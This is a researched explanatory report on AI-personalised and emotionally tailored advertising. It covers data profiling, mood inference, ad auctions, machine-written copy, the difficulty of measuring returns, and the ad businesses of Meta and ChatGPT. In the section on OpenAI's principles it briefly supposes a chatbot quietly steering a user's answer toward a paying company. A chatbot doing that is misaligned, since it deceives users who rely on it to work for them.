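# AI-Personalised Emotional Advertising: Whether It Pays and What Harm It Does

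## How personalised advertising works and what would make it profitable

Personalised advertising is paid promotion that software selects or composes using data about the person who will see it. A familiar example is an advertisement for a product the person looked at last week. With AI, software can also estimate somebody's personality or mood and change an advertisement's words, pictures or voice to suit. Marketers and economists argue over whether fitting an advertisement to a person earns more than it costs, and who gets the money. Regulators, philosophers and psychologists argue over how the practice affects the people it targets, including whether it serves or manipulates them.

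Both arguments easily go wrong because "personalised" covers practices that work differently. *Targeting* means choosing who sees an advertisement. A mattress company might pay to show the same advertisement to everyone who has just moved house. *Tailoring* means changing what the advertisement says or shows. For the same mattress, the company might show a line about spinal support to somebody who reads about back pain and a discount to a bargain hunter. *Emotional tailoring* means tailoring to a mood, fear, hope or emotional need that software has inferred. Somebody who posts at three in the morning about a dreadful week at work might see "You've carried enough today. Sleep."

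Profit from targeting people is not evidence that personalising messages pays. AI is currently more useful for targeting than for personalising messages, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), which presents work by Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University and Sandra Matz of Columbia University.

### Collecting data and building a profile

Suppose Ana looks at a mattress on a shop's website and leaves without buying it. The page contains a pixel, a small piece of code that a social media platform supplies to advertisers, and the pixel reports her visit to the platform.

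In December 2020 the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered nine companies, including the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, to describe how they handle data (FTC, 2024). Their answers are now a few years old but unusually detailed. The companies recorded between five and 135 measures of how people used each service, 28 on average. Most of those that sold advertising also bought data from brokers on things such as household income, location and interests. Most let advertisers upload lists of their own customers. The platform matched each list to its accounts and showed advertisements to those customers or to a "lookalike audience" of people who resemble them. The companies also held data on people who had never opened an account.

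The platform infers more about a person from this material. A *profile* is all the stored and inferred facts about a person that an advertising system uses. Companies usually inferred age, gender and interests, and a few also inferred marital status, education, household income and home ownership. Some interest categories, such as "newlyweds" and "divorce support", revealed more than interests. Several companies could not give the regulator a clear list of what they held, and some produced spreadsheets with thousands of attributes.

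### Guessing a mood

Software can guess how people feel from their writing, voice, face and online activity. For text, engineers train a model on sentences that people have labelled as sad, angry or cheerful, and the model scores new sentences by their resemblance to the labelled ones. Voice analysis usually uses pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and facial analysis uses the position of the brows, eyelids and mouth. Other clues need no microphone or camera, such as activity at three in the morning from someone who normally stops at eleven, frantic scrolling, or four visits to the same article on insomnia. All of these methods rely on patterns that accompanied a feeling in past data rather than observing the feeling itself, so they can misread a signal that has more than one possible cause. For example, someone may raise their voice because they are angry or because the phone line is bad.

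Conversations with chatbots may turn out to be the richest source of information for advertisers. Teeny points out in Kellogg Insight that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that the chatbot could prompt them to reveal something useful for advertising.

It is harder to establish how far platforms already infer people's moods to sell things. The FTC found at least one company that tracked keystrokes inside its app, which the company said was for security and fraud detection. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists activity history, location and the content of the advertisement as examples of inputs to its main advertising model, and does not mention mood. That omission may matter less than it seems to, because a model that predicts clicks from a long record of behaviour can detect signs of a sleepless week without anyone labelling them "anxious".

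An inference can also be wrong about most people and still be profitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten lies awake worrying, and that worriers buy the mattress at a rate of 8 in 10,000 while everyone else buys at 1 in 10,000. The rate across the whole population is then 1.7 in 10,000. If software flags a group as worried and is right about only three in ten of them, the group still buys at 3.1 in 10,000, nearly double the average. The label is useful to the seller even though seven in ten of the people flagged see advertisements about a distress they do not have. A label can even help when it is wrong about everybody. If the people whom software marks as "lonely at night" are really nurses on late shifts, they may still want a good mattress.

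### The auction and the prediction

When Ana opens Instagram and a space for an advertisement comes up, the platform has to choose one from tens of millions of candidates. A system named Andromeda first narrows these to a few thousand (Meta, 2024), and larger models then rank what remains. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), the central model behind that ranking learns from the content of advertisements and from records of how people engaged with them, to help predict the chance of a click and the chance of a *conversion*, meaning the action an advertiser wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up.

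Advertisers set a budget and a goal, and may say what a result is worth to them. The platform then bids automatically on their behalf to show Ana an advertisement. Meta explains in its guide for developers that the system bids high when showing the advertisement is likely to achieve the goal and low when it is not. The highest bid does not necessarily win, because the platform combines the bid with the predicted chance of a response and a score for the advertisement's quality, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

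A sofa company will pay a platform $30 for a sale, and a mattress company will pay $20. The platform predicts that Ana has a 1 in 10,000 chance of buying the sofa and a 3 in 10,000 chance of buying the mattress. Showing her the sofa ad is worth 0.3 cents on average and showing her the mattress ad is worth 0.6 cents, so if ad quality is ignored, the platform shows her the mattress ad. Better prediction therefore changes which ads people see, even if the wording of the ads stays the same.

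All this has to happen in well under a second. Meta (2026) reports that its newer ranking model responds in about a tenth of a second. It also reports that, since the model launched on Instagram in late 2025, improved targeting has raised conversions by 3% and the click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) by 5% among targeted users.

### Writing the message

Machine-written emotional copy is older than ChatGPT. By 2015, Persado, a New York software company, had sorted human emotion into 19 categories, including gratitude, fear and love, and Citibank was using its software to phrase promotional emails (Fortune, 2015). Large financial companies also invested in Persado. Goldman Sachs led a $30 million funding round in 2016, joined by earlier backers including the venture arms of Citi and American Express (Clancy, 2016).

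*How marketers are increasingly using A.I. to persuade you to buy* (Morris, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the method. A client supplied an advertisement written by a person. Persado's software split it into elements such as layout, imagery and language, then generated 16 new versions using a database of more than a million marketing phrases that the company's staff had labelled. The versions were shown to test audiences, the client chose among the most effective, and a human approved every message before it went out. For one electronics sale, a message suggesting exclusivity ("You're on our list") worked better than one suggesting urgency ("Over before you know it"). Assaf Baciu, a Persado co-founder, attributed about 60% of the improvement to better emotional appeals, though this is the company's estimate of its own product.

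Persado sold emotional wording for groups, based on broad demographic data and the results of earlier campaigns. It did not track individuals. Baciu gave the example of a financial company whose elite customers respond to "proactivity" while new prospects respond to "security". Persado stayed in business after the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and was still adding press coverage to its website in January 2026.

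Those models have cut the marginal cost of writing an advertisement to near zero, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). The supply is now practically unlimited, but engineers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba warn in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) that machine-written text does not guarantee more clicks than human text. In June 2026 Meta announced tools that ask the advertiser only for context and guidance, as Hale (2026) reported in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. By October it also had a studio that turns one video into several versions with different captions, lengths or endings, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).

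With so many versions, the hard part is choosing among them. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system in use at Meta in which a language model proposes messages, a second model trained on past experiments screens them, and a live test moves traffic away from the weak ones. This procedure finds a message that works well on an audience, rather than writing one for an individual such as Ana.

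Writing a unique title for every pairing of user and advertisement is impractical, according to *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for search advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. The system condenses each person's click history into a string of numbers and sorts people with similar strings into 256 groups, so each advertisement needs titles for at most 256 groups rather than for every user. It then writes and stores titles for at most five groups per advertisement, those that look most interested. When GPT-4.1 judged the titles, those written for individuals were 5.4 percentage points ahead of those written for groups. Compared with a system that already used machine-written titles, the group titles raised clicks by 1.789% on the advertisements where they were selected.

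Baidu, the Chinese search company, tailors advertising text to the words somebody has just searched for, which requires no guess about personality. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's system, which has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026. A language model drafts the longer description that accompanies an advertisement's title. Other models check whether the draft contains knowledge relevant to the search and stays faithful to the advertiser's own page, and the first model revises it in response to their criticisms.

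A chatbot doesn't need ready-made titles because it already writes a new reply for each person. If Ana tells a shopping assistant that the price frightens her, it can mention monthly payments next, and if she says she hasn't slept since her divorce, it can talk about comfort. Teeny remarks in Kellogg Insight that people have trouble adjusting like this as they talk, even in one-to-one conversation.

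### Counting the sales an advertisement caused

When Ana buys the mattress, the platform records a conversion. But she had already been looking at that mattress, which is partly why the system picked her, and she might have bought it anyway. *Incremental sales* are the sales that would not have happened without the advertisement. To count them, an advertiser withholds the advertisement from a random set of people and compares their purchases with those of people who saw it. Suppose 2,000 people buy out of a million who saw the advertisement, and 1,500 buy out of another million, chosen at random, who did not. The platform can truthfully report 2,000 conversions, even though the advertisement caused only 500 of those sales.

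Purchases are so rare that engineers often optimise for something else. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's text-writing tool on clicks because conversions were too sparse and noisy, although they call conversions the true goal. Advertisers who received the new version got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had the previous version, but we can't tell from the experiment how many extra purchases this produced.

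### The break-even rule

For an advertiser, tailoring pays when

$$N \times \Delta p \times m > C,$$

where $N$ is the number of people reached, $\Delta p$ the amount by which tailoring raises the average person's chance of buying, $m$ the profit on one sale before advertising costs, and $C$ the added cost of tailoring. The comparison is with the same advertisement, untailored, in front of the same people.

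In an invented example, an ordinary campaign reaches one million people and produces 500 incremental sales at $20 profit each, or $10,000. If tailoring improves that result by 10%, it adds 50 sales and $1,000 in profit. That is a tenth of a cent per person reached, so tailoring must cost less than that per person to be profitable.

The ceiling depends heavily on what is on sale. At $200 profit per mattress, it rises to one cent. It depends just as much on the size of the improvement, and 10% may be generous. Chen and colleagues measured a 1.789% gain in clicks. Nobody has shown that this gain carries over in full to sales, but if it did, the example would yield about nine extra sales and $179, or just under 0.02 cents per person.

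Personalised advertising also requires spending on data, software, testing and checking, on top of the price of generating text. Only 75% of the titles from the finished Douyin model passed a test for invented facts, so the company runs a further filter before any title goes live. Part of this cost is the same whether a campaign reaches ten thousand people or a hundred million, which favours large advertisers and, even more, platforms that can build the tool once for all their advertisers.

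It is also hard to tell whether the rule holds. In the example, the ordinary advertisement leads to 2,000 purchases per million people and the tailored one to 2,050. Two groups of a million that saw identical advertisements would often differ by 60 purchases by chance, so an advertiser of this size could run the experiment properly and still not know whether the tailoring had worked.

### Who keeps the gain

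Even where tailoring creates value, the advertiser may not keep it, because it bids against rivals for Ana's attention. Suppose the winner pays the runner-up's bid, a common auction rule. Showing Ana an advertisement is worth 1.2 cents to one mattress company and 1.0 cent to its competitor. The first company wins, pays 1.0 cent and keeps 0.2. If it alone then acquires a tool that makes its advertisements 10% more valuable, the showing is worth 1.32 cents to it. It still pays 1.0 cent, so it keeps 0.32. Once the competitor gets the same tool, it bids 1.1 cents. The first company now pays 1.1 cents and keeps 0.22, so the platform collects 0.10 of the 0.12 cents that the tool added.

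If only the competitor had bought the tool, the first company would have paid 1.1 cents for a showing still worth 1.2, halving its margin. Advertisers can therefore have good reason to adopt a technology that leaves them, as a group, hardly better off. How much of the gain goes to the platform depends on how many bidders have the tool and whether it helps them equally.

Platforms' own experiments are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. *OneLatent* (2026) reports a week-long test of a better prediction model in September 2026 on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Showings of advertisements rose by 2.566% and advertisers' total spending by 5.157%, so advertisers spent roughly 2.5% more per showing. They may have gained enough extra customers to more than cover the increase, but the published results do not include their profits. *MetaStrategy* (2026), which tests a ranking system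 for a recommendation service with hundreds of millions of daily users, counts advertisers' costs as commercial value for the platform. In that test the value of transactions rose by 2.83%, while the changes in advertising spending and in the number of transactions were too small to distinguish from chance.

Platforms also need to break even on the models they run. Meta says that simply adding hardware to run bigger models is economically unsustainable, and that more complex models are profitable only if total costs do not grow in step with their complexity.

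Sometimes the platform itself makes the AI tool. Meta's text generator, for example, is built into the software that advertisers use to buy space. Such a tool can pay for itself by increasing what advertisers spend. An independent supplier such as Persado has no auction revenue, so it has to charge the advertiser. If it charges by the message or by subscription, it gets paid whether or not sales increase. In the invented campaign, a supplier that charged a tenth of a cent per person would take the whole $1,000, leaving the mattress company with no gain from selling fifty more mattresses.

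## The case that it will be very profitable

The people who expect the largest profits mostly run, or invest in, the companies that sell advertising space. Their argument begins with the auction, where better predictions make each showing worth more and so raise the bids. Cheap machine-written copy also lets in small businesses that could never afford an agency, and more bidders push prices up further. Then there are chatbots. Meta and Google have had to infer much of what their users want to buy, whereas chatbot users often state their goals outright, as Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) points out. (Meta now uses conversations with its own chatbot to choose advertisements too.)

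This is mainly an argument about platforms, because advertisers have to pay the higher bids.

### Meta's third quarter of 2026

Meta is the best test of the first part of the argument, because nearly all its revenue comes from advertising and it already uses AI at every stage of the auction. In the three months to September 2026, it earned $63.06 billion from advertising, 26% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more advertisements and charged an average of 14% more for each one. Together, these increases account for nearly all the growth, and price contributed more than volume.

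Better prediction could explain the rising price, because it would make each showing more valuable. But the price would also rise if more advertisers joined the auction, if Meta showed a larger share of its advertisements in rich countries, or if shoppers spent more. The 3% rise in conversions that Meta measured for its newer ranking model on Instagram supports the first explanation. That is much smaller than the 14% increase in price, although Meta makes many such improvements and their effects add up.

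Meta's automated tools handle a large part of this business. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that advertising bought through its fully automated tools had passed an annual run rate of $60 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Meta sells most of these tools under the name Advantage+. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some material about the product. The software selects the audience and where in Meta's apps the advertisement appears, and moves money towards the versions that do best. It can also alter the pictures and text.

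The $60 billion includes money that advertisers would have spent without AI. If a shoe shop used to choose its audience by hand and now lets the software choose, its whole budget counts towards that figure, even if it spends no more than before.

Meta's costs have grown much faster than its revenue. Meta (2026) reported that total quarterly revenue rose by $13.4 billion from a year earlier, while costs rose by $20.9 billion. Operating income fell by 37% to $13.0 billion. The operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, halved from 40% to 20%.

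*Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta's capital spending, largely on data centres and the machines inside them, was $34.91 billion for the quarter and is expected to reach $135 billion to $145 billion for the whole of 2026. Free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was minus $2.12 billion for the quarter. Most of the quarter's capital spending has yet to reduce reported profit and will count against later quarters, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years the company uses it.

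AI advertising may still be profitable. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the squeeze to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as to AI spending. The AI spending also pays for much besides advertising, including Muse, Meta's new personal agent, and the large general-purpose models behind it. If better prediction produced even 25% of the rise in advertising revenue, it would bring in more than $3 billion a quarter. That could easily cover the cost of the advertising models, even while Meta as a whole spends more cash than it takes in. Meta's headline results do not separate the advertising models from the rest of the company, so outsiders cannot check this.

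### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

*Conversational advertising* is paid promotion placed beside or inside a chatbot's answers. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test this in ChatGPT. It wanted more revenue because most people use ChatGPT for free and running the most advanced models is, as Fortune put it, "brutally expensive". The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions have no advertisements.

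OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the software selects advertisements. It compares companies' advertisements with the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats, and any advertisements the person has clicked on or hidden. If several advertisers fit, it shows the most relevant one first. Somebody looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit in a labelled box, separate from the answer.

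Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT whether foam or springs are better for a bad back. If the system treats this as a shopping question, the topic alone could trigger a mattress ad. Depending on her country and settings, the system may also use her earlier chats and ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about her. If she talked last week about moving into a tiny flat, she might see an ad from a company that sells narrow beds. OpenAI says the advertiser would not see her chats, memories or personal details, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

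OpenAI's ad system has come to resemble Meta's in important ways. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid by the click or bid for a result such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI now has its own tracking pixel and offers "custom audiences", which in advertising usually means uploaded customer lists. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting, and how well custom audiences fit that promise depends on how small an audience OpenAI allows.

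Advertisers can also describe in ordinary language the kind of conversation they want their ads to appear beside. Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till complained in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* that OpenAI gives almost no instructions beyond advising against bare keywords.

For the February test, OpenAI excluded anyone who said they were under 18 and anyone its software predicted was under 18. It also kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics", giving health, mental health and politics as examples. This rules out many of the conversations in which people are most distressed, provided the software recognises them. But the boundary is hard to draw. A user who writes that she hasn't slept since her divorce and asks what to do about her bedroom could be talking about her health, her marriage or her furniture. OpenAI's examples do not include loneliness,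 debt or trouble at work.

Five principles govern the whole scheme, which OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out before the test began:

- **Mission alignment:** advertising exists to support OpenAI's mission and make AI more widely available.
- **Answer independence:** advertisements do not influence answers, and they stay separate and clearly labelled.
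- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
- **Choice and control:** people can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for advertising, or pay for a version without advertisements. Free users can also refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not try to maximise time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

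Some of these principles reduce revenue, at least in the short run. An answer that quietly steered Ana towards the paying company would probably sell more mattresses than a labelled box under a neutral answer. The business reason for restraint is that people might otherwise stop asking ChatGPT what to buy. Axios notes that advertising threatens one of the main attractions of chatbots, which is that they work for the user. Anthropic, a rival, used a Super Bowl commercial to declare that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of advertisements. OpenAI reported in March that its measures of consumer trust had not changed and that few people dismissed the advertisements. These results are encouraging for OpenAI, but they cover less than two months, and trust could erode more slowly than that.

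### How fast the revenue is growing

OpenAI's advertising revenue reached a run rate of $100 million in under two months. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) took a Reuters report to mean that OpenAI had already earned more than $100 million after six weeks, but eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) gives the figure as an annualised pace. Six weeks at that pace would bring in about $11.5 million.

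By 31 August the run rate was $1 billion and OpenAI was selling ads in more than 40 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that it had 20,000 advertisers in late August. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were on sale in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The October total includes every advertiser that had ever run a campaign, so some may have tried it once and left.

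In the newest figures, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that ChatGPT ads had an annualised run rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A run rate can mislead when business is seasonal. AdExchanger gives the example of an ice cream brand that bases its projections on July. Cyber Monday is a similar peak for online shops, so the $2 billion figure is probably the better guide to ordinary trading.

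Even so, this is quick growth for a business less than a year old, and advertisers are spending real money. OpenAI had given many of them free credits, but told AdExchanger that the $1 billion did not include those credits.

The price of advertisements was falling, so the growth, at least in the early months, came from showing more of them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reported that the price of a thousand views dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks. The drop seems to count against the theory that better information raises bids, though the opening price of a new product is partly a guess. The lower price also made the advertisements much easier to justify. A company that earns $200 on each mattress needs one extra sale per 3,333 views to break even at $60, but only one per 8,000 at $25.

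There is less evidence about advertisers' profits. OpenAI's best example is an online shop that achieved a threefold return on its advertising spending over 28 days, which normally means $3 of sales for each $1 spent. If the shop keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, it makes 75 cents on that $3 and loses 25 cents overall. It needs a margin of at least a third to break even, even assuming that nobody would have bought without the advertisement. A controlled test could show how many customers would have bought anyway, but OpenAI did not say whether the shop had run one.

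### The forecasts

Axios reported that OpenAI has told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030.

OpenAI will almost certainly miss the first of these targets. If the run rate climbed in a straight line between the reported figures and the $3 billion pace lasts until New Year, advertising revenue for 2026 will be roughly $900 million, a little over a third of the target. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the forecasting firm eMarketer, called the target "all but impossible" after the August announcement, and a strong holiday season has not made up the shortfall. Advertising would also be a small part of the $35 billion or so in revenue that OpenAI expects from all sources this year.

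Missing the 2026 target does not rule out reaching the 2030 one. Digiday calculated that revenue would have to more than triple every year to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years. Starting from $3 billion, it would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year, which is still extraordinary growth.

The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, so $100 billion would be about $36 a year from each. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, and even the Cyber Monday pace amounts to only $2.50 a year from each. The number of users would therefore little more than double, while revenue per user would have to rise more than fourteenfold. OpenAI has room to increase it, because advertising is still new in most of the 89 countries and many users see no ads. Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue is equivalent to about $250 billion a year, so OpenAI is proposing to build a business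 two-fifths that size by the end of the decade.

Outside forecasters are far more cautious. eMarketer expects companies in the United States to spend $5.41 billion on advertising across all chatbots in 2030. OpenAI's figure is global, so the two are not directly comparable. But if eMarketer is right, OpenAI would need nearly $95 billion from the rest of the world to reach its figure, even if it won all the US spending.

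The same firm is more optimistic about AI in search, where it expects advertising to grow from 0.7% of American search advertising to 13.6% in 2029, Axios reported. Google and Microsoft are also competing for that money. Both forecasts could be right if much of the growth goes to AI features inside ordinary search engines. The technology could then succeed as the optimists expect, but with the profit going to a different company.

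### How much should a company spend on advertising?

OpenAI can take its $100 billion from Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, or companies can start spending more on advertising altogether. Economists have a standard rule for when a company should do the latter. Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published it in 1954, in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality*:

$$\frac{A}{pQ} = \frac{\varepsilon_A}{\varepsilon_p}$$

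Here $A$ is spending on advertising, $p$ the price and $Q$ the quantity sold, so the left side is advertising as a share of sales. On the right, $\varepsilon_A$ is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when advertising rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the percentage by which it falls when the price rises by 1%.

The rule comes from asking when a company should stop. It should keep adding advertising until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of profit. With $c$ as the cost of making one more unit, this means

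$$(p-c)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial A} = 1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{A}{pQ} = \frac{p-c}{p}\,\varepsilon_A .$$

The best share of revenue to spend on advertising is the profit margin multiplied by the response to advertising. A company that has also set its price to maximise profit has a margin of $1/\varepsilon_p$, where $\varepsilon_p$ measures how strongly customers respond to price. The more readily customers leave over price, the closer to cost the company must charge. Substituting this margin gives the rule that the best share is the response to advertising divided by $\varepsilon_p$.

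Suppose a mattress company has sales of $10 million a year. It charges $800 for a mattress that costs $600 to make and deliver, a margin of 25%. That is the most profitable margin if a 1% price rise would reduce sales by 4%. If 1% more advertising would raise sales by 0.1%, the company should spend 0.1/4, or 2.5%, of its sales on advertising, which is $250,000 a year.

If AI doubles the response, so that 1% more advertising brings 0.2% more sales, the best share of sales to spend on advertising also doubles, to 5%. That would be $500,000 on sales of $10 million, but the extra advertising also increases sales. If the old budget would still have produced $10 million in sales, the new best budget is about $595,000 and sales rise to about $11.9 million. The company's annual profit after advertising grows by roughly $130,000, from $2.25 million to about $2.38 million, while the platforms that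 sell it advertising collect about $345,000 more.

That example illustrates the optimists' case and shows why platforms can be more enthusiastic than their customers, but it depends on a particular kind of improvement. If AI instead made every dollar of advertising as effective as two are now, 1% more advertising would still bring only 0.1% more sales, because every dollar would have improved equally. The best share would stay at 2.5%. Sales and the advertising budget would both rise by about 8%, whereas in the first example the budget more than doubled. A tool that finds the most likely buyers first could even lower the share, since further spending would go to people who are harder to persuade.

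Chatbots could also affect the bottom of the fraction. Ana can ask ChatGPT to compare twelve mattresses in a minute, which should make her more sensitive to price. If a 1% price rise cut the company's sales by 8% instead of 4%, the best share would return to 2.5%, even with the doubled response to advertising. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

### Relevance and emotion

Very little of this revenue is evidence about emotional tailoring, because Meta earns its money mainly by predicting who will respond to which advertisement, and OpenAI starts by matching advertisements to the topic of the conversation.

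ChatGPT's main attraction for advertisers may make emotional appeals less useful. Agencies told AdExchanger that ChatGPT reaches people who are close to buying. Someone who asks which mattress to get for under $900 already wants one, so a relevant offer at a fair price may be enough. But many other advertisements appear beside questions that show less intent to buy. A person who wants help structuring a résumé, for example, might see an advertisement for Canva, a design tool. The advertiser then has to create some of the desire, so an appeal to nerves about a job interview could be more effective, although advertisers struggle to measure sales that come weeks later.

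Software trained on clicks and purchases may start using emotional wording without anyone asking it to. Such wording could already be adding to Meta's revenue, though nobody could tell from the published figures.

Advertisements that can hold a conversation are the better opportunity for emotional tailoring. OpenAI said in January that people might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Such an agent could adjust its pitch to Ana as she talks, which a labelled box cannot do. OpenAI reached its $1 billion run rate before those tests began, so the agents did not contribute to it.

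## The case that tailoring adds little profit

The revenue in the optimists' case is money that advertisers spent. Sceptics doubt that advertisers earned it back, and doubt even more that tailoring messages to individuals will help. They argue that it is hard to measure how much an advertisement sold, that rivals copy each other's tools, and that a chatbot may lose users' trust once it starts selling.

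### Why advertisers often cannot tell whether advertising pays

A randomised test needs very large groups to show whether an advertisement paid. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo between 2007 and 2011. The median campaign reached more than a million people, and the retailers could count purchases in shops as well as online.

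A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer kept about half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the advertising had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, giving 17.5 cents of profit for 14 cents spent. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign. But purchases were rare and large, so spending varied widely between people (the standard deviation was $75), which makes an average increase of 35 cents hard to detect.

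To detect a difference of $\Delta$ dollars per person between two groups of equal size, each group needs roughly

$$N = 2\left(\frac{3\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The 3 is Lewis and Rao's standard: the real difference should be three times the size of a typical chance difference, so that the test detects it about nine times in ten. Because the formula squares $\Delta$, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

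The formula gives these numbers for the typical campaign, if we invent a 10% improvement from tailoring:

| What the retailer wants to know | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Did a campaign with a 25% return sell anything at all? | 35 cents | 830,000 |
| Did it return 25%, or only break even? | 7 cents | 21 million |
| Did tailoring make it 10% more effective? | 3.5 cents | 83 million |
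| Did a campaign return 10%, or only break even? | 2.8 cents | 129 million |

The last test would need 258 million people, about three-quarters of the US population. The tailoring test would need about 165 million people, and would show only that tailoring had some effect, not that the extra sales covered its cost.

Smaller tests give imprecise estimates. Suppose the retailer puts a million people in each group and measures a return of 25%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of returns compatible with the data, would run from losing half the money to doubling it. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median interval in the real experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide.

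Some companies skip the random group and compare people who saw the advertisement with people who did not. In 2008 the president of comScore, a measurement company, called this method straightforward and reported a 300% improvement among viewers. Lewis and Rao object that if that figure were true, advertising space should have cost at least ten times as much as it did. Like Ana, the viewers were probably already more likely to buy, and better targeting makes this bias worse.

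With so little feedback, similar companies can spend very different shares of their revenue on advertising for years. Lewis and Rao found that the online broker ETrade spent 12.63% of its revenue on advertising, while TD Ameritrade, with a similar business and the same margin, spent about 1.8%.

This uncertainty doesn't prove that advertising loses money, since a range from losing half the money spent to doubling it also includes excellent profits. The difficulty mainly affects big, established companies, although they do most of the spending. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. An unknown company that sells three mattresses a week will notice if an advertisement brings in ten more sales, so small businesses that enter the market thanks to cheap machine-written copy may find it easier to tell whether their advertising works.

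### Evidence from eBay and television

eBay found that much of its search advertising had been paying for customers it would have had anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested what happened when the company stopped buying advertisements on searches that included its own name, such as "tablet computer ebay". Most of the people who would have clicked the advertisement clicked the free link to eBay instead.

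For searches without the name, the researchers varied the advertising at random between regions and compared sales. Lewis and Rao report that, in an early version of the study, the advertisements accounted for an estimated 0.44% of eBay's sales and had an average return of minus 68%. The confidence interval extended to plus 16%, so even an experiment costing tens of millions of dollars could not rule out a profit.

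Those advertisements did win over new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers, whose buying they did not change. A system that could tell new customers from regular ones would have wasted much less. This supports better targeting, but it doesn't show whether better wording would have helped.

Television advertising has produced similar results. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged supermarket goods. The study had no random groups to compare, so it used accidental differences in how much advertising each city saw in a given week. These differences arise because companies buy most television advertising in bulk and well in advance, so the amount a city sees depends partly on which slots happen to be free. The estimates allow for prices, seasons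 and lasting differences between stores.

For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by about 0.014%. Sales at the invented mattress company in the Dorfman–Steiner example responded seven times as strongly. With a 30% profit margin, the median brand's most profitable advertising budget under the Dorfman–Steiner rule would be only about 0.4% of sales.

More than 80% of the brands lost money on a given week of advertising, with the rest of their campaign held fixed. About a third profited from the whole campaign compared with not advertising at all, though the gain was statistically clear for only 12%. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers fear for their jobs if their advertising proves unprofitable, and that others start out overestimating how well it works.

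All these results predate generative AI, and a television commercial shown to a whole city is a poor proxy for one written for Ana. But they indicate how large an improvement some advertisers need. Among brands whose advertising seemed to help sales, the median brand would need an effect 5.37 times as large for a week's advertising to pay. Machine-written text raised clicks by about 2% in the Douyin test and 7% in Meta's, and messages matched to personality have often given weak results. Gains of a few percent could make a campaign profitable if it was already close to breaking even, but most of these campaigns would still lose money.

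### Is online attention overvalued?

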